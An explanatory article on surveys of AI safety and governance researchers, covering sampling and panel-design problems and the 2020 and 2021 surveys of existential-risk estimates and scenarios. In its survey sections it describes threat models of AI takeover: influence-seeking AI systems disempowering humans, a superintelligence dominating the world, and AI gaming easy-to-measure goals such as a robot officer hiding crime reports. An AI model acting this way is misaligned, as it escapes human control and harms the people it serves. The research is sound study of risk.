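# Surveys of AI Safety and Governance Researchers' Strategic Views

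## Who is surveyed, and what a survey can show about change

Surveys of AI safety and governance researchers collect the judgements of people who work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Safety researchers use technical methods, such as testing whether an AI model does what its developers intended, while governance researchers work through policy, law and institutions. Since 2008, various groups have asked these researchers how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, what form that catastrophe would take, how fast the technology will advance and which work would help most. It is hard to tell from the surveys whether the researchers' disagreements are narrowing, largely because the field kept growing and its membership kept changing between surveys.

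Nobody can measure the frequency of an event that has never happened, so a funder choosing between a technical laboratory and a policy institute has to rely on judgement. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021) wanted to know which dangers leading researchers found most plausible, because analysing even one in detail takes a long time. They also thought that prominent researchers' views influence everyone else's, so the full range of those views should be public. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which explains a large survey of AI researchers in general, argues more broadly that any policy on a new technology already depends on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding.

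Experts' estimates of AI risk are guesses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) warns that the AI risk specialists it surveyed have no track record as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. A survey of this field is good evidence of what its members think, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

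### The main terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a world dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. The wording varies, and *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, an introduction from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, pairs extinction with "permanent and severe disempowerment". Someone who expects people to willingly hand control to AI systems that share their values might count that as disempowerment but not as a catastrophe.

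A risk scenario, which some researchers call a threat model, describes a way AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take control from humans. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, illegitimate power. War is another scenario.

Surveys often ask for the conditional probability of a scenario, meaning its probability given that a catastrophe has happened. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15%, with 10 points for misaligned takeover and 5 for war. The conditional probability of war is then 5/15, or one third. If the researcher later halves the takeover figure to 5 points, the conditional probability of war rises to one half, even though their estimate of the chance of war hasn't changed.

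Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most work, but every survey defines it differently. 80,000 Hours uses the term for AI that rivals people at nearly all mental work, or at least at the most economically valuable kinds. A definition that also includes plumbing and nursing is harder to meet, so one person can give two different dates for "AGI" without contradiction.

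Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. The usual argument for a fast takeoff starts with a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research even faster. The speed of takeoff is a separate question from the date of AGI. A researcher can expect AGI in twenty years and a takeoff of weeks, or AGI next year and a takeoff of decades, and these views call for different preparations.

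### A population without a membership list

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton and 80,000 Hours, 2023) gives an estimate of about 400. A 2025 count that 80,000 Hours cites found 1,100 people, but it covered only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours' own estimate is a few thousand.

Counting authors gives yet another answer. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to filter the matches. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched safety keywords alone, of whom only 1,233 had two or more papers in the set. The larger figure includes a student who once co-wrote a paper on making models robust, and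 both figures may omit a lawyer who writes briefings for ministers.

The edge of the field is also moving. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a count from 2026, a language model sorted the papers that three large machine-learning conferences had accepted. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Five of the 9 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the compilers' list. In 2026 the figure was 150 of the 954 papers whose text the compilers could retrieve. So a survey that goes out through the well-known safety organisations probably reaches a shrinking share of the people who publish on the subject. (Conference papers are an imperfect guide here, since a lot of safety work appears only as reports, preprints and blog posts.)

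Among the papers with known links to organizations, authors from the AI companies Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appear on 107, 74 and 51 respectively. Open Philanthropy is credited as a funder in 120, compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. This concentration matters for sampling because colleagues read the same memos and argue with each other, so twenty answers from one office carry less information than twenty from people who have never met. If the people in that office don't respond to the next survey, the average can change even if nobody's views have.

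Surveyors therefore devise their own ways of finding respondents. Clarke and colleagues wrote to researchers at a set of named organisations, plus some independents. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, let people decide for themselves whether their work counted, and recruited mainly from one conference's attendee database. Saeri and colleagues recruited through their own database, referrals from participants, a public self-nomination form and personal networks, and then screened for experience or publications. They could calculate a response rate only for the database and referrals, where 163 of the 826 people invited responded (20%). Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation through the open form or personal networks and did not respond.

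AI researchers in general are easier to survey. AI Impacts defines its population as people who have published at any of six venues, and in 2023 it wrote to everyone in that group whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people. With a list like that, surveyors can look up people who did not reply and compare them with those who did. Safety and governance researchers are only a small part of that list, and no equivalent exists for them alone.

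Most surveys of the field also leave out researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their author network were within either the safety or the ethics community. Agreement among safety researchers therefore does not amount to agreement among everyone who studies how AI might affect people.

### One-off surveys, repeated surveys and panels

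A one-off survey, such as the one Clarke and colleagues ran in August 2020, shows views at a single date. Researchers can ask respondents how their views have changed, but the answers depend on memory. In *Longitudinal Surveys*, Datta, O’Muircheartaigh and Scherpf (2020) regard opinions as especially hard to report in retrospect, and give the example of trying to recall what you thought of the president on a particular day last March.

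In a repeated survey, researchers ask a new sample the same questions each time. AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions this way since 2016, though in 2023 it expanded its survey population from two publication venues to six. In a panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, researchers ask the same people the same questions more than once.

A repeated survey measures net change, the movement in the total, while a panel also measures gross change, which counts every individual who moved. The encyclopedia entry *Longitudinal Research* gives the example of two censuses that show a growing share of people in service jobs. The totals don't show who entered or left those jobs, and the population also changed between the censuses through ageing and migration.

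A hypothetical survey of ten researchers shows how much this can mislead. The researchers estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the first column below lists their answers. Two years later, the three least worried have left for other work, and three newcomers who each answer 20% have replaced them. The other seven give the same answers as before.

| | First survey | Second survey |
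|---|---|---|
| Answers, in % | 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30 | 10, 10, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30 |
| Mean | 15 | 20 |
| Median | 15 | 20 |
| Interquartile range | 20 | 5 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 9 | 4 |

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten. The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers when they are ranked. The interquartile range is the gap between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranked list. With ten people, those are the third from the bottom and the third from the top, so in the first survey the range is 25 minus 5, or 20. The mean absolute deviation is the average distance between each answer and the mean, whether the answer is above or below it. In the first survey the distances are 13, 12, 10, 5, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 15, which add up to 90 and average 9.

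Someone who saw only the two sets of results would conclude that the field had become more worried and closer to agreement, even though nobody had changed their mind.

A panel that kept in touch with all ten original members would correctly find a mean of 15% both times. But if the three who left the field stopped answering, the remaining seven would have a mean of 20%, and comparing that with the original 15% would bring back the false rise. Comparing the seven with their own earlier answers avoids this error. This risk is one reason Datta and colleagues consider falling participation more damaging to a panel than a single weak round is to a repeated survey. They also note that a panel can cost less when the population is rare, as it is here, because the surveyors have to find its members only once. However, a panel recruited in 2023 continues to represent the people who were in the field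 that year, and they may soon be a minority because the field is growing so fast.

A repeated survey can also show no change when individual researchers have changed their views. If one researcher moves from 5% to 25% and another moves from 25% to 5%, the list of answers is the same as before.

The choice of statistic also matters. If the 30 in the first survey were 90, the mean would rise from 15 to 21 and the mean absolute deviation from 9 to 15.4, but the median would stay at 15 and the interquartile range at 20. In a sample of a few dozen, one or two extreme answers can therefore make disagreement appear to grow or shrink, depending on the measure. Measures of spread also describe how much people differ, not how unsure each person is, so ten researchers who each answer 50% because they have no idea would have a spread of zero.

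### Three things "convergence" could mean

Researchers' views could converge on the probability of catastrophe, on which scenarios matter most, or on what to do. For example, one hypothetical researcher, Ana, might put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40% and fear misaligned takeover most, while another, Ben, might put it at 4% and mostly fear war.

Suppose that after some years Ana and Ben both give a probability of 15%. Ana still has takeover in mind and Ben still has war, so they would spend a grant on quite different projects. Or suppose Ben comes to agree with Ana that takeover is the main danger but keeps his estimate of 4%. They now agree on the scenario, but their probabilities differ tenfold. Or suppose neither changes their view of the risks, but both come to support a law that makes AI developers report serious incidents. A survey of policy views would show them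 agreeing, although Ana supports the law because she wants early signs of models misbehaving and Ben because he worries about failures in military systems.

Agreement on the first two points does not settle the third either. Ana and Ben could agree on a probability and a scenario but disagree about a pause in AI development, if Ana thinks it would give researchers more time and Ben thinks it would let less careful developers take the lead. Questions about priorities often ask whether an area should get more resources than it has now, so someone who answers "more" one year and "about the same" the next may have changed their answer only because the area's funding grew.

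For five-point ratings, Saeri and colleagues counted answers as a consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They set no such threshold for probabilities and reported the whole distributions instead. They also separate disagreements about facts, such as who is exposed to a given risk, from disagreements about values, such as who ought to bear responsibility for it. Better evidence could in principle settle the factual disagreements. Ana and Ben's disagreement over a pause seems factual because it depends on how rival developers would behave, but evidence might not settle it if they also disagree about how much present benefit is worth giving up for a safer future.

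## A one-off questionnaire on how an AI catastrophe would happen

In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues tried to measure disagreements like the one between Ana and Ben over takeover and war. They sent an online questionnaire to 135 prominent safety and governance researchers, received 75 responses (56%) and published a summary in June 2021. Surveys like this are rare. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists six surveys of AI experts in general on the dangers of advanced AI but only two of safety and governance researchers: this one and one about how likely a catastrophe is.

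The invitations went mainly to universities and non-profits. The university centres included Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Mila in Montreal. The other organisations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Future of Life Institute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, AI Impacts, the Partnership on AI and the funder Open Philanthropy. Clarke and colleagues also invited some independent researchers. Their list does not include OpenAI or DeepMind, although both companies already had safety teams.

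The oldest detailed scenarios came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. By 2020 other researchers had criticised these scenarios and proposed alternatives, but most of those existed only as blog posts, without peer review. Clarke and colleagues thought it was no longer clear which scenarios experts believed.

### Five scenarios and "other"

Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then estimate the probability that each scenario was how it happened. Every figure is therefore a conditional probability. Clarke and colleagues chose the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussions:

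- "Superintelligence": a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and the future then holds very little of what people value. The label comes from Bostrom's 2014 book.
- Influence-seeking AI: training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future. This is part 2 of *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the safety researcher Paul Christiano.
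- Easy-to-measure goals: AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people actually care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence. This is part 1 of Christiano's essay.
- War: humans fight a war that developments in AI have made worse, and they cause the catastrophe through deliberate acts such as using nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. Without the developments in AI, it would not have happened.
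- Misuse: one or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of the kind just described.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives everyday examples of these in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021). For easy-to-measure goals, he imagines a robot police officer that is told to lower the crime rate and does so by making crimes as hard as possible to report. His examples of misuse range from terrorists with new bioweapons to a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever. The misuse figure therefore combines AI-enabled human takeover with attacks that might kill everyone, and readers can't tell which a respondent had in mind.

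The sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else, and respondents could describe what they meant in a comment.

### What the researchers answered

None of the five scenarios stood out, with medians between 10% and 12.5%, compared with 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five and 25% for "other", because a few people gave very high answers. Every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. This skew also explains why the six medians add up to at most 82.5%, even though each person's answers should add up to 100%.

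The medians were nearly tied, but individual respondents often had strong opinions. Someone with no idea which scenario was likelier might give each of the six options about 17%. Yet 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, 89% to at least two and 64% to at least three. Nearly two-thirds therefore put at least 70% of their probability on just three options. Using a cut-off of 5% instead, 77% of respondents rated at least one scenario that low, and 51% at least two.

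The six options had interquartile ranges of 15 to 31 percentage points and mean absolute deviations of 9 to 18 points. For "Superintelligence", the first and third quartiles were 5% and 20%, and answers were on average 13 points from the mean.

Respondents also rated how certain they were of their answers, from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as people are that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on four). The median rating was 2, and few respondents were as certain of their estimates as people are of the die's odds.

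Such low confidence makes the spread of answers harder to interpret. If a researcher would answer 5% for war on Monday and 15% on Thursday, some of the apparent disagreement between that researcher and a colleague is noise. Separating noise from disagreement would have required asking the same people again a few weeks later.

The figure for "other" may be high partly because the published literature was missing a good part of what worried the field. Clarke and colleagues report that most of the scenarios respondents described in their comments had no public write-up. However, at least a few comments described variations on "Superintelligence" or on Christiano's two scenarios, so the figure also partly reflects how narrow the five descriptions were.

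"Superintelligence", influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals all involve AI systems that pursue something other than what people want, and most of the community's discussion was about dangers of this sort. The median respondent gave the three scenarios a combined probability of 50%. Half the respondents therefore thought misaligned AI was at least as likely as not to be behind a catastrophe, while the other half thought war, misuse or something else was at least as likely.

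### Disagreement without camps

To help readers judge the mean absolute deviation, Clarke and colleagues offer a benchmark. Suppose respondents were evenly split into six camps, each certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of people would answer 100% and the rest 0%, so the mean would be 16.7%. The people who answered 100% would be 83.3 points from the mean, and everyone else 16.7 points from it. The mean absolute deviation would be

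1/6 × 83.3 + 5/6 × 16.7 = 13.9 + 13.9 ≈ 28 points.

The observed values of 9 to 18 are between a third and two-thirds of that benchmark, which is exact only when the mean is a sixth. If the mean is *m*, the mean absolute deviation can be at most 2*m*(1 − *m*), which it reaches when everyone answers either 0% or 100%. For "Superintelligence", with a mean between 15% and 18%, the maximum is 26 to 30 points, so the observed 13 is about half of it. For "other", with a mean of 25%, the maximum is 37.5 points.

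But a value halfway to the maximum could come from very different fields. The table compares the surveyed field with four imaginary ones. In the mixed field, half the respondents belong to the six camps and half give every option 17%. In the graded field, each respondent assigns 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% to the six options, and every order is equally common.

| | Median for one option (%) | Mean absolute deviation (points) | Interquartile range (points) | Respondents giving 10% or less to at least one option |
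|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 17% to everything | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Six certain camps | 0 | 28 | 0 | 100% |
| Mixed field | 17 | 14 | 17 | 50% |
| Graded field | 12.5 | 11 | 20 | 100% |
| Clarke and colleagues | 10 to 12.5 (20 for "other") | 9 to 18 | 15 to 31 | 96% |

If respondents were split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option, the interquartile range for every option would be zero, because five-sixths of people would give it 0% and both quartiles would be 0%. The smallest range in the survey was 15 points. The mixed field fits the two measures of spread, but half of its members consider no option unlikely, compared with only 4% of the real respondents. The graded field comes closest, although all of its members give 10% or less to three options and only 64% of the real respondents did. Some researchers must have spread their probability more evenly than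 the graded field does, and those who gave their favourite option 70% spread it less evenly.

In 2020, most of the respondents seem to have taken several scenarios seriously and ranked them differently. They disagreed, but much less than rival schools of thought would, and a researcher who assigns a 10% probability to a colleague's top-ranked scenario has some reason to support work on it.

The answers show little sign of larger blocs, such as one worried about misaligned AI and another about what people do with AI. Members of the first bloc would give high figures to both "Superintelligence" and influence-seeking AI, so the answers to those two scenarios would rise and fall together. When a reader asked about this, Clarke posted the correlations between scenarios, which were all weak. Answers that have to add up to 100% are slightly negatively correlated anyway, by about −0.2 on average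 for six options with equal spread. Clarke added that the correlations might have been stronger if the survey had not told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

Alexander found the graphs in the unpublished full paper hard to read, but he read them as showing that people in government and policy were somewhat more concerned about war and misuse, while technical people were somewhat more concerned about failures to make AI systems pursue the right goals. He put the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%. He had expected war and misuse to rank highest overall, because people could do terrible things with AI before the more speculative scenarios became possible.

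Clarke and colleagues saw the results as a reason to study the neglected scenarios and look for new ones, because respondents considered "Superintelligence" no more likely than the others even though it had received far more scrutiny. They acknowledged that further progress might be difficult, since researchers had already tried to clarify these issues and still disagreed, but argued that few people had tried very hard. A survey from a single date can't show whether those earlier attempts had brought views any closer together, so it can't settle how difficult further progress would be. The subject was still unsettled in 2025, when *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported a new survey designed partly to measure how convincing AI experts find various risk scenarios.

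### What respondents remembered about changing their minds

The questionnaire's best evidence that views have changed relies on respondents' memories. In it, 69% of them reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field.

Each respondent had to reconstruct an old opinion that they may never have expressed as a probability. By 2020 criticism of the "Superintelligence" scenario was well known among researchers, and a respondent who had come to accept that criticism could easily overestimate how firmly they had once believed in the scenario. Respondents also had different starting points, so one might have been comparing 2020 with 2008 and another with 2019. The survey also missed anyone who had left the field by August 2020.

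Even if respondents remembered their earlier views perfectly, there would still be a selection problem. Bostrom's scenario was for years the best-known argument for working on AI risk, so the field probably attracted people who found it unusually convincing at first. Some of them would have become less convinced over time even without new evidence. The 69% figure counts everyone whose view moved, however slightly, so a drop from 90% to 20% counts the same as a drop from 20% to 18%. The survey also can't show whether opinions about the scenario had become more alike, since nobody measured how much they differed before.

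Clarke and colleagues warn against taking the 69% as a sign that researchers had stopped believing in fast takeoff, because respondents may have come to think that some other catastrophe would happen first. Suppose a researcher expects a single AI system to make a sudden leap around 2060, sees a 30% chance that this ends in catastrophe, and has no other scenario in mind. The probability of the "Superintelligence" scenario is then 30%, and its conditional probability, given an AI catastrophe, is 100%. Later, without changing their opinion about takeoff, the researcher decides there is a 20% chance that war or a gradual loss of control will cause a catastrophe before 2060. The chance of getting as far as the leap is now 80%, so the scenario's probability falls to 0.8 × 30% = 24%, and its conditional probability falls to 24/(24 + 20), or about 55%.

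This explanation fits the history. Clarke and colleagues note that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in roughly the previous four years. Someone who joined the field in 2014 would have had few alternatives to consider in their first year.

Some researchers did change their minds about takeoff, though. Ben Garfinkel, in the discussion of the essay *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), recalls that a number of people became much more sympathetic to slow takeoff when arguments for it were eventually published. He does not claim that a consensus had formed against fast takeoff. Both explanations are probably true of some respondents, and the published summary does not break down their reasons. Alexander concluded from the survey that researchers' concerns had "diversified a lot over the past few years". The list of published scenarios had certainly grown,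 but the survey can't show whether researchers disagreed with each other more in 2020 than in 2015 or had each just added more items to their own list of worries.

### Criticisms, and how the authors answered them

Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped. Clarke and colleagues had worded the scenarios to avoid some of this, excluding wars from misuse and limiting the easy-to-measure goals scenario to cases where neither of the other two misalignment scenarios also occurred. But if a government started a war using AI systems that then escaped its control and killed the survivors, respondents could reasonably have classified this as either war or influence-seeking AI.

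The difficulty had already come up in testing, before the questionnaire went out. In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* (2021), Clarke describes about ten trial runs in which a tester filled in the survey during a call while thinking aloud. One tester would suggest a change to whether the scenarios excluded each other, and the next would suggest changing it back. Clarke concluded that the field had no way of dividing up the possibilities that most participants would accept. He also suspected that even respondents who were happy with the categories had different versions of each scenario in mind. If so, they were answering different questions without anyone analysing the results noticing, and the survey could overstate or understate how much their beliefs differed.

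The rule about skipping unfamiliar scenarios also meant that each scenario's average could come from a slightly different group of people. Clarke warns in the same retrospective that people who have thought longer about a scenario are likely to take it more seriously, so a strict entry requirement can bias the answers. This may partly explain why the six published means add up to slightly more than 100%.

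Readers also criticised the definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which Clarke and colleagues defined as an existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader noticed that this technically includes a world in which nobody has built AGI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation, if a well-designed AGI would have prevented the war. Another objected that it lumped together using AI too much and using it too little, which have opposite remedies.

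One author replied that they had meant to include such cases, because different decisions about AI would have avoided the catastrophe either way, but that they should have said so in the instructions. The author guessed that most participants never thought of this, though at least one commented that they remembered being unsure what to include. The ambiguity matters most for the "other" option. The 2050 war doesn't fit the survey's description of war, which requires that developments in AI helped cause the catastrophe, and it doesn't fit any of the other four descriptions either. Respondents who counted such cases would have had to put them under "other", which may have raised that option's median, the highest in the survey.

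The authors regretted the label "Superintelligence". Bostrom's book of that name describes many scenarios, and they had used its title for the one they thought most readers remembered. Respondents who went by the title might have included slower takeovers or ones involving several AI systems, but the description covered only a single system that rises quickly. The label could have distorted answers to the question about change even more, because respondents trying to remember their first year in the field may have remembered what they thought of the book.

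Outsiders could check little of this, since Clarke and colleagues published only an abbreviated version of the results and offered the full version on request. They had promised participants that only the three of them would see the raw answers. Clarke later called this frustrating, because they would have liked more people to help with the analysis. They also hadn't preregistered the study, meaning that they hadn't committed to hypotheses and methods before seeing the data. Clarke admits to having mostly hoped that interesting findings would emerge from the results. Their first set of conclusions was flawed, and they had to start again. They also asked what arguments motivated respondents to work on AI risk, but some people misunderstood or rejected the categories, and they could draw no clear conclusions from the answers.

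The lack of preregistration matters little for the medians and ranges, which only describe people's answers. It matters more for claims about patterns, because researchers who look through enough numbers will usually find some. Clarke thought in hindsight that they should have used more open questions and seriously considered interviews, where the interviewer can check that both sides mean the same thing. A commenter with experience of running surveys agreed in part, but warned that open questions tire people out and that those who give up differ from those who finish. The commenter suggested doing interviews as a separate study, either before the questionnaire to develop hypotheses or after it to explore the results.

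In 2023 a reader, Maxime Riché, tried to work out priorities from the survey results by matching each scenario to the kind of work that would make it less likely. Riché concluded that improving cooperation would be about half as important as solving the hard version of the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Partial solutions to alignment would be as important as solving the hard version. Clarke doubted that the survey could support such conclusions, because respondents had been very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work can reduce several risks. For example, better cooperation can make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Clarke thought it more useful to compare specific plans.

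Riché answered that uncertainty was a reason to spread effort over several kinds of work, not a reason to ignore the survey, unless someone had better information. He also doubted that the three misalignment scenarios overlapped much with war and misuse. He mainly wanted to know whether the various fields were within a factor of ten of each other in importance, leaving aside how tractable or neglected each one was.

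Riché has a point about uncertainty, but his method has another problem, which neither of them raised. Averaging conditional probabilities gives every respondent equal weight, no matter how likely they think a catastrophe is, and according to Alexander their estimates of that ranged from 0.1% to 100%. In a survey of two people, one might put the overall risk at 50%, with 40 points for misaligned AI and 10 for war, and the other might put it at 1%, with 0.2 points for misaligned AI and 0.8 for war. Their conditional probabilities for misaligned AI are 80% and 20%, which average to 50%, so the two dangers appear equally important. But if you average the actual risks, misaligned AI gets 20.1% and war 5.4%, nearly four times less. To rank the dangers by size, Riché would have needed each respondent's overall estimate alongside their answers about scenarios, but Clarke and colleagues had promised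 not to share individual answers.

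## How wording and sampling change the answers

Clarke and colleagues kept individual answers private, but one of them posted the averages for the overall risk. In August 2020, the median respondent put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 10%, and the mean was 23%. Nine months later, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, asked an overlapping group about only one kind of AI catastrophe. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports a median answer of 30% and a mean of 40%.

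The broader question drew lower estimates than the narrower one, which is the reverse of what one would expect. Anyone who gives a 30% chance of catastrophe from AI systems that don't do what people intended should give at least a 30% chance of catastrophe from AI of any kind, including war and misuse. If everyone in a group is consistent, the group's median and mean can't be lower for the broad question than for the narrow one. Someone who compared the two medians but ignored the wording would conclude that researchers' estimates had tripled in less than a year.

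### Two surveys nine months apart

Bensinger asked two questions about the chance that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. The first was about the chance of this happening because humanity did not do enough technical safety research, and the second was about the chance of it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answer to the first question was 20%, and the mean was about 30%.

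Bensinger explained "enough" by asking people to imagine a similar world that made a huge effort. For example, ten thousand top researchers, running as emulations on computers, might work on safety for 200 subjective years before anyone built AGI.

He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Open Philanthropy passed the survey to colleagues who worked on long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work before. The total of 117 recipients is approximate. At OpenAI, for instance, the representative posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members and guessed how many of them fitted that description.

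| | Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Bensinger, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 135 | about 117 |
| People who answered | 75 (56%) | 44 (38%) |
| Event | Any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended |
| How people answered | Picked from 33 listed probabilities | Wrote their own number |
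| Median | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |

Clarke and colleagues also asked two variations of the question. The first, about a catastrophe within the next 50 years, produced a median of 5% and a mean of 12%. The second asked respondents to suppose that people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationality community (overlapping movements that supplied much of the field's money and staff) did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median rose to 25% and the mean to 32%. Respondents therefore thought that their own community's future work would remove a good part of the risk, as people who had chosen this career were likely to believe.

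Small samples produce unstable averages, so part of the gap between the two surveys could be chance. With a mean of 40%, answers are most spread out if 40% of people answer 100% and everyone else answers 0%, which gives a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49. With 44 answers, the standard error (roughly, how far a sample's mean typically falls from the population's mean) is 0.49/√44 = 0.074. In the same worst case, the standard error for the August 2020 survey is √(0.23 × 0.77)/√75 = 0.049. The difference between the means then has a standard error of about 0.09, and the actual difference was nearly twice that, at 0.17. Real answers were less extreme than this worst case, so chance alone is a poor explanation. However, the formula assumes that answers are independent, and answers from colleagues aren't.

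### How much of the gap comes from MIRI

The five people who named MIRI as their employer gave a mean of 80% on the misalignment question, compared with 27.8% for the 22 people who named another employer. The mean for all 27 was

(5 × 0.80 + 22 × 0.278)/27 ≈ 0.37.

If MIRI had had the same share as in August 2020, one person in 43, the mean would have been

(1 × 0.80 + 42 × 0.278)/43 ≈ 0.29.

Reducing MIRI's share of the sample from 19% to 2%, with every answer unchanged, lowers the mean by about 8 points, roughly half of the 17-point gap between the surveys. The resulting mean of 29% is still higher than the 23% that Clarke and colleagues found for a broader question. Removing MIRI altogether would lower the mean only to 27.8%.

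The calculation leaves out the 17 people who didn't name an employer, whose mean was about 45%. One possible explanation for that figure is that five or six of them worked at MIRI and answered like their colleagues there, while the rest answered like everyone else. In that case, 10 or 11 of the 17 MIRI researchers Bensinger invited would have taken part (about 60%), compared with about a third of the other recipients, and MIRI's true share of the sample would be closer to a quarter than a fifth. This is only a guess, and 32 respondents to the August 2020 survey didn't name an employer either.

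OpenAI staff in Bensinger's survey gave a mean of about 21% on the misalignment question, less than the average for people outside MIRI. Clarke and colleagues didn't invite OpenAI staff, which should have raised their result if it had any effect, so the difference between the surveys is slightly harder to explain. They did invite people from eight organisations that Bensinger left out, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reweighting for these groups would require knowing how their members answered.

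The surveyors also used different criteria for whom to include. Clarke and colleagues looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, whereas Bensinger wanted anyone researching long-term AI topics. Bensinger guessed that his group therefore included more people who worked on making AI safe but hadn't thought much about forecasting the risk. Clarke and colleagues' group, surveyed in August 2020, might include more people who had spent a day working out a careful estimate but mainly worked on something else, such as biosecurity.

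Bensinger ran the survey partly because he suspected that researchers at different organisations disagreed so much that the choice of whom to invite would matter a lot. He also wanted to check his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic centres would assign a probability above 10% to a statement close to his research question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations did so (58%), or 10 of 15 if only technical researchers count (67%). Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but the result also made him doubt his original claim. That doubt seems justified, because nobody had surveyed these researchers in 2017 and the apparent decline is measured from a guess.

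### What else differed between the surveys

Respondents could easily have known that Bensinger worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high. He warned that this might have influenced them, especially those who had followed the online argument that led to the survey. Respondents could also have felt pressure to give lower estimates. One participant in the August 2020 survey later recalled worrying that an honest answer of around 65% might make the field look weird. This person gave that figure anyway, but others may have chosen a lower one.

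The answer options in the August 2020 survey may have encouraged low estimates. Of the 33 options, fourteen were below 10%, starting at 0.0001%, and only two were above 90%. From 10%, the options rose in steps of five points to 95%, followed by 100%. The middle option was 20%, so an unsure respondent who picked an option near the middle would have given a fairly low estimate. Bensinger argued that so many fine distinctions at the low end suggest to people that low answers are normal. He was less convinced that listing the low numbers first mattered, although he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65%.

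Including very small percentages in the list does let people with low estimates answer more accurately. If the list had only multiples of five, someone who believed 0.01% and someone who believed 1% would both have had to choose 0% or 5%, even though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. But the small percentages may mislead people who have no settled estimate.

Bensinger thought that because his survey was much shorter, it might have attracted people who were busier or less interested in the topic. It isn't obvious whether such people would give higher or lower estimates.

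The surveys also described the bad outcome in different words. One of the August 2020 survey's authors thought the two definitions meant nearly the same thing, but that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe". The author also suspected that some respondents read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", despite the definition they were given.

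Neither definition specifies how much of the future's value has to be lost. Bensinger would count a loss of 10% as an existential catastrophe, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term only when most of humanity's potential is lost. A researcher who is sure that mistakes with AI will destroy 30% of the future's potential value should answer 100% under Bensinger's definition and 0% under Ord's. Bensinger left the threshold vague because he expected most AI disasters to destroy nearly all of the value. He later said he would probably include a number if he ran the survey again.

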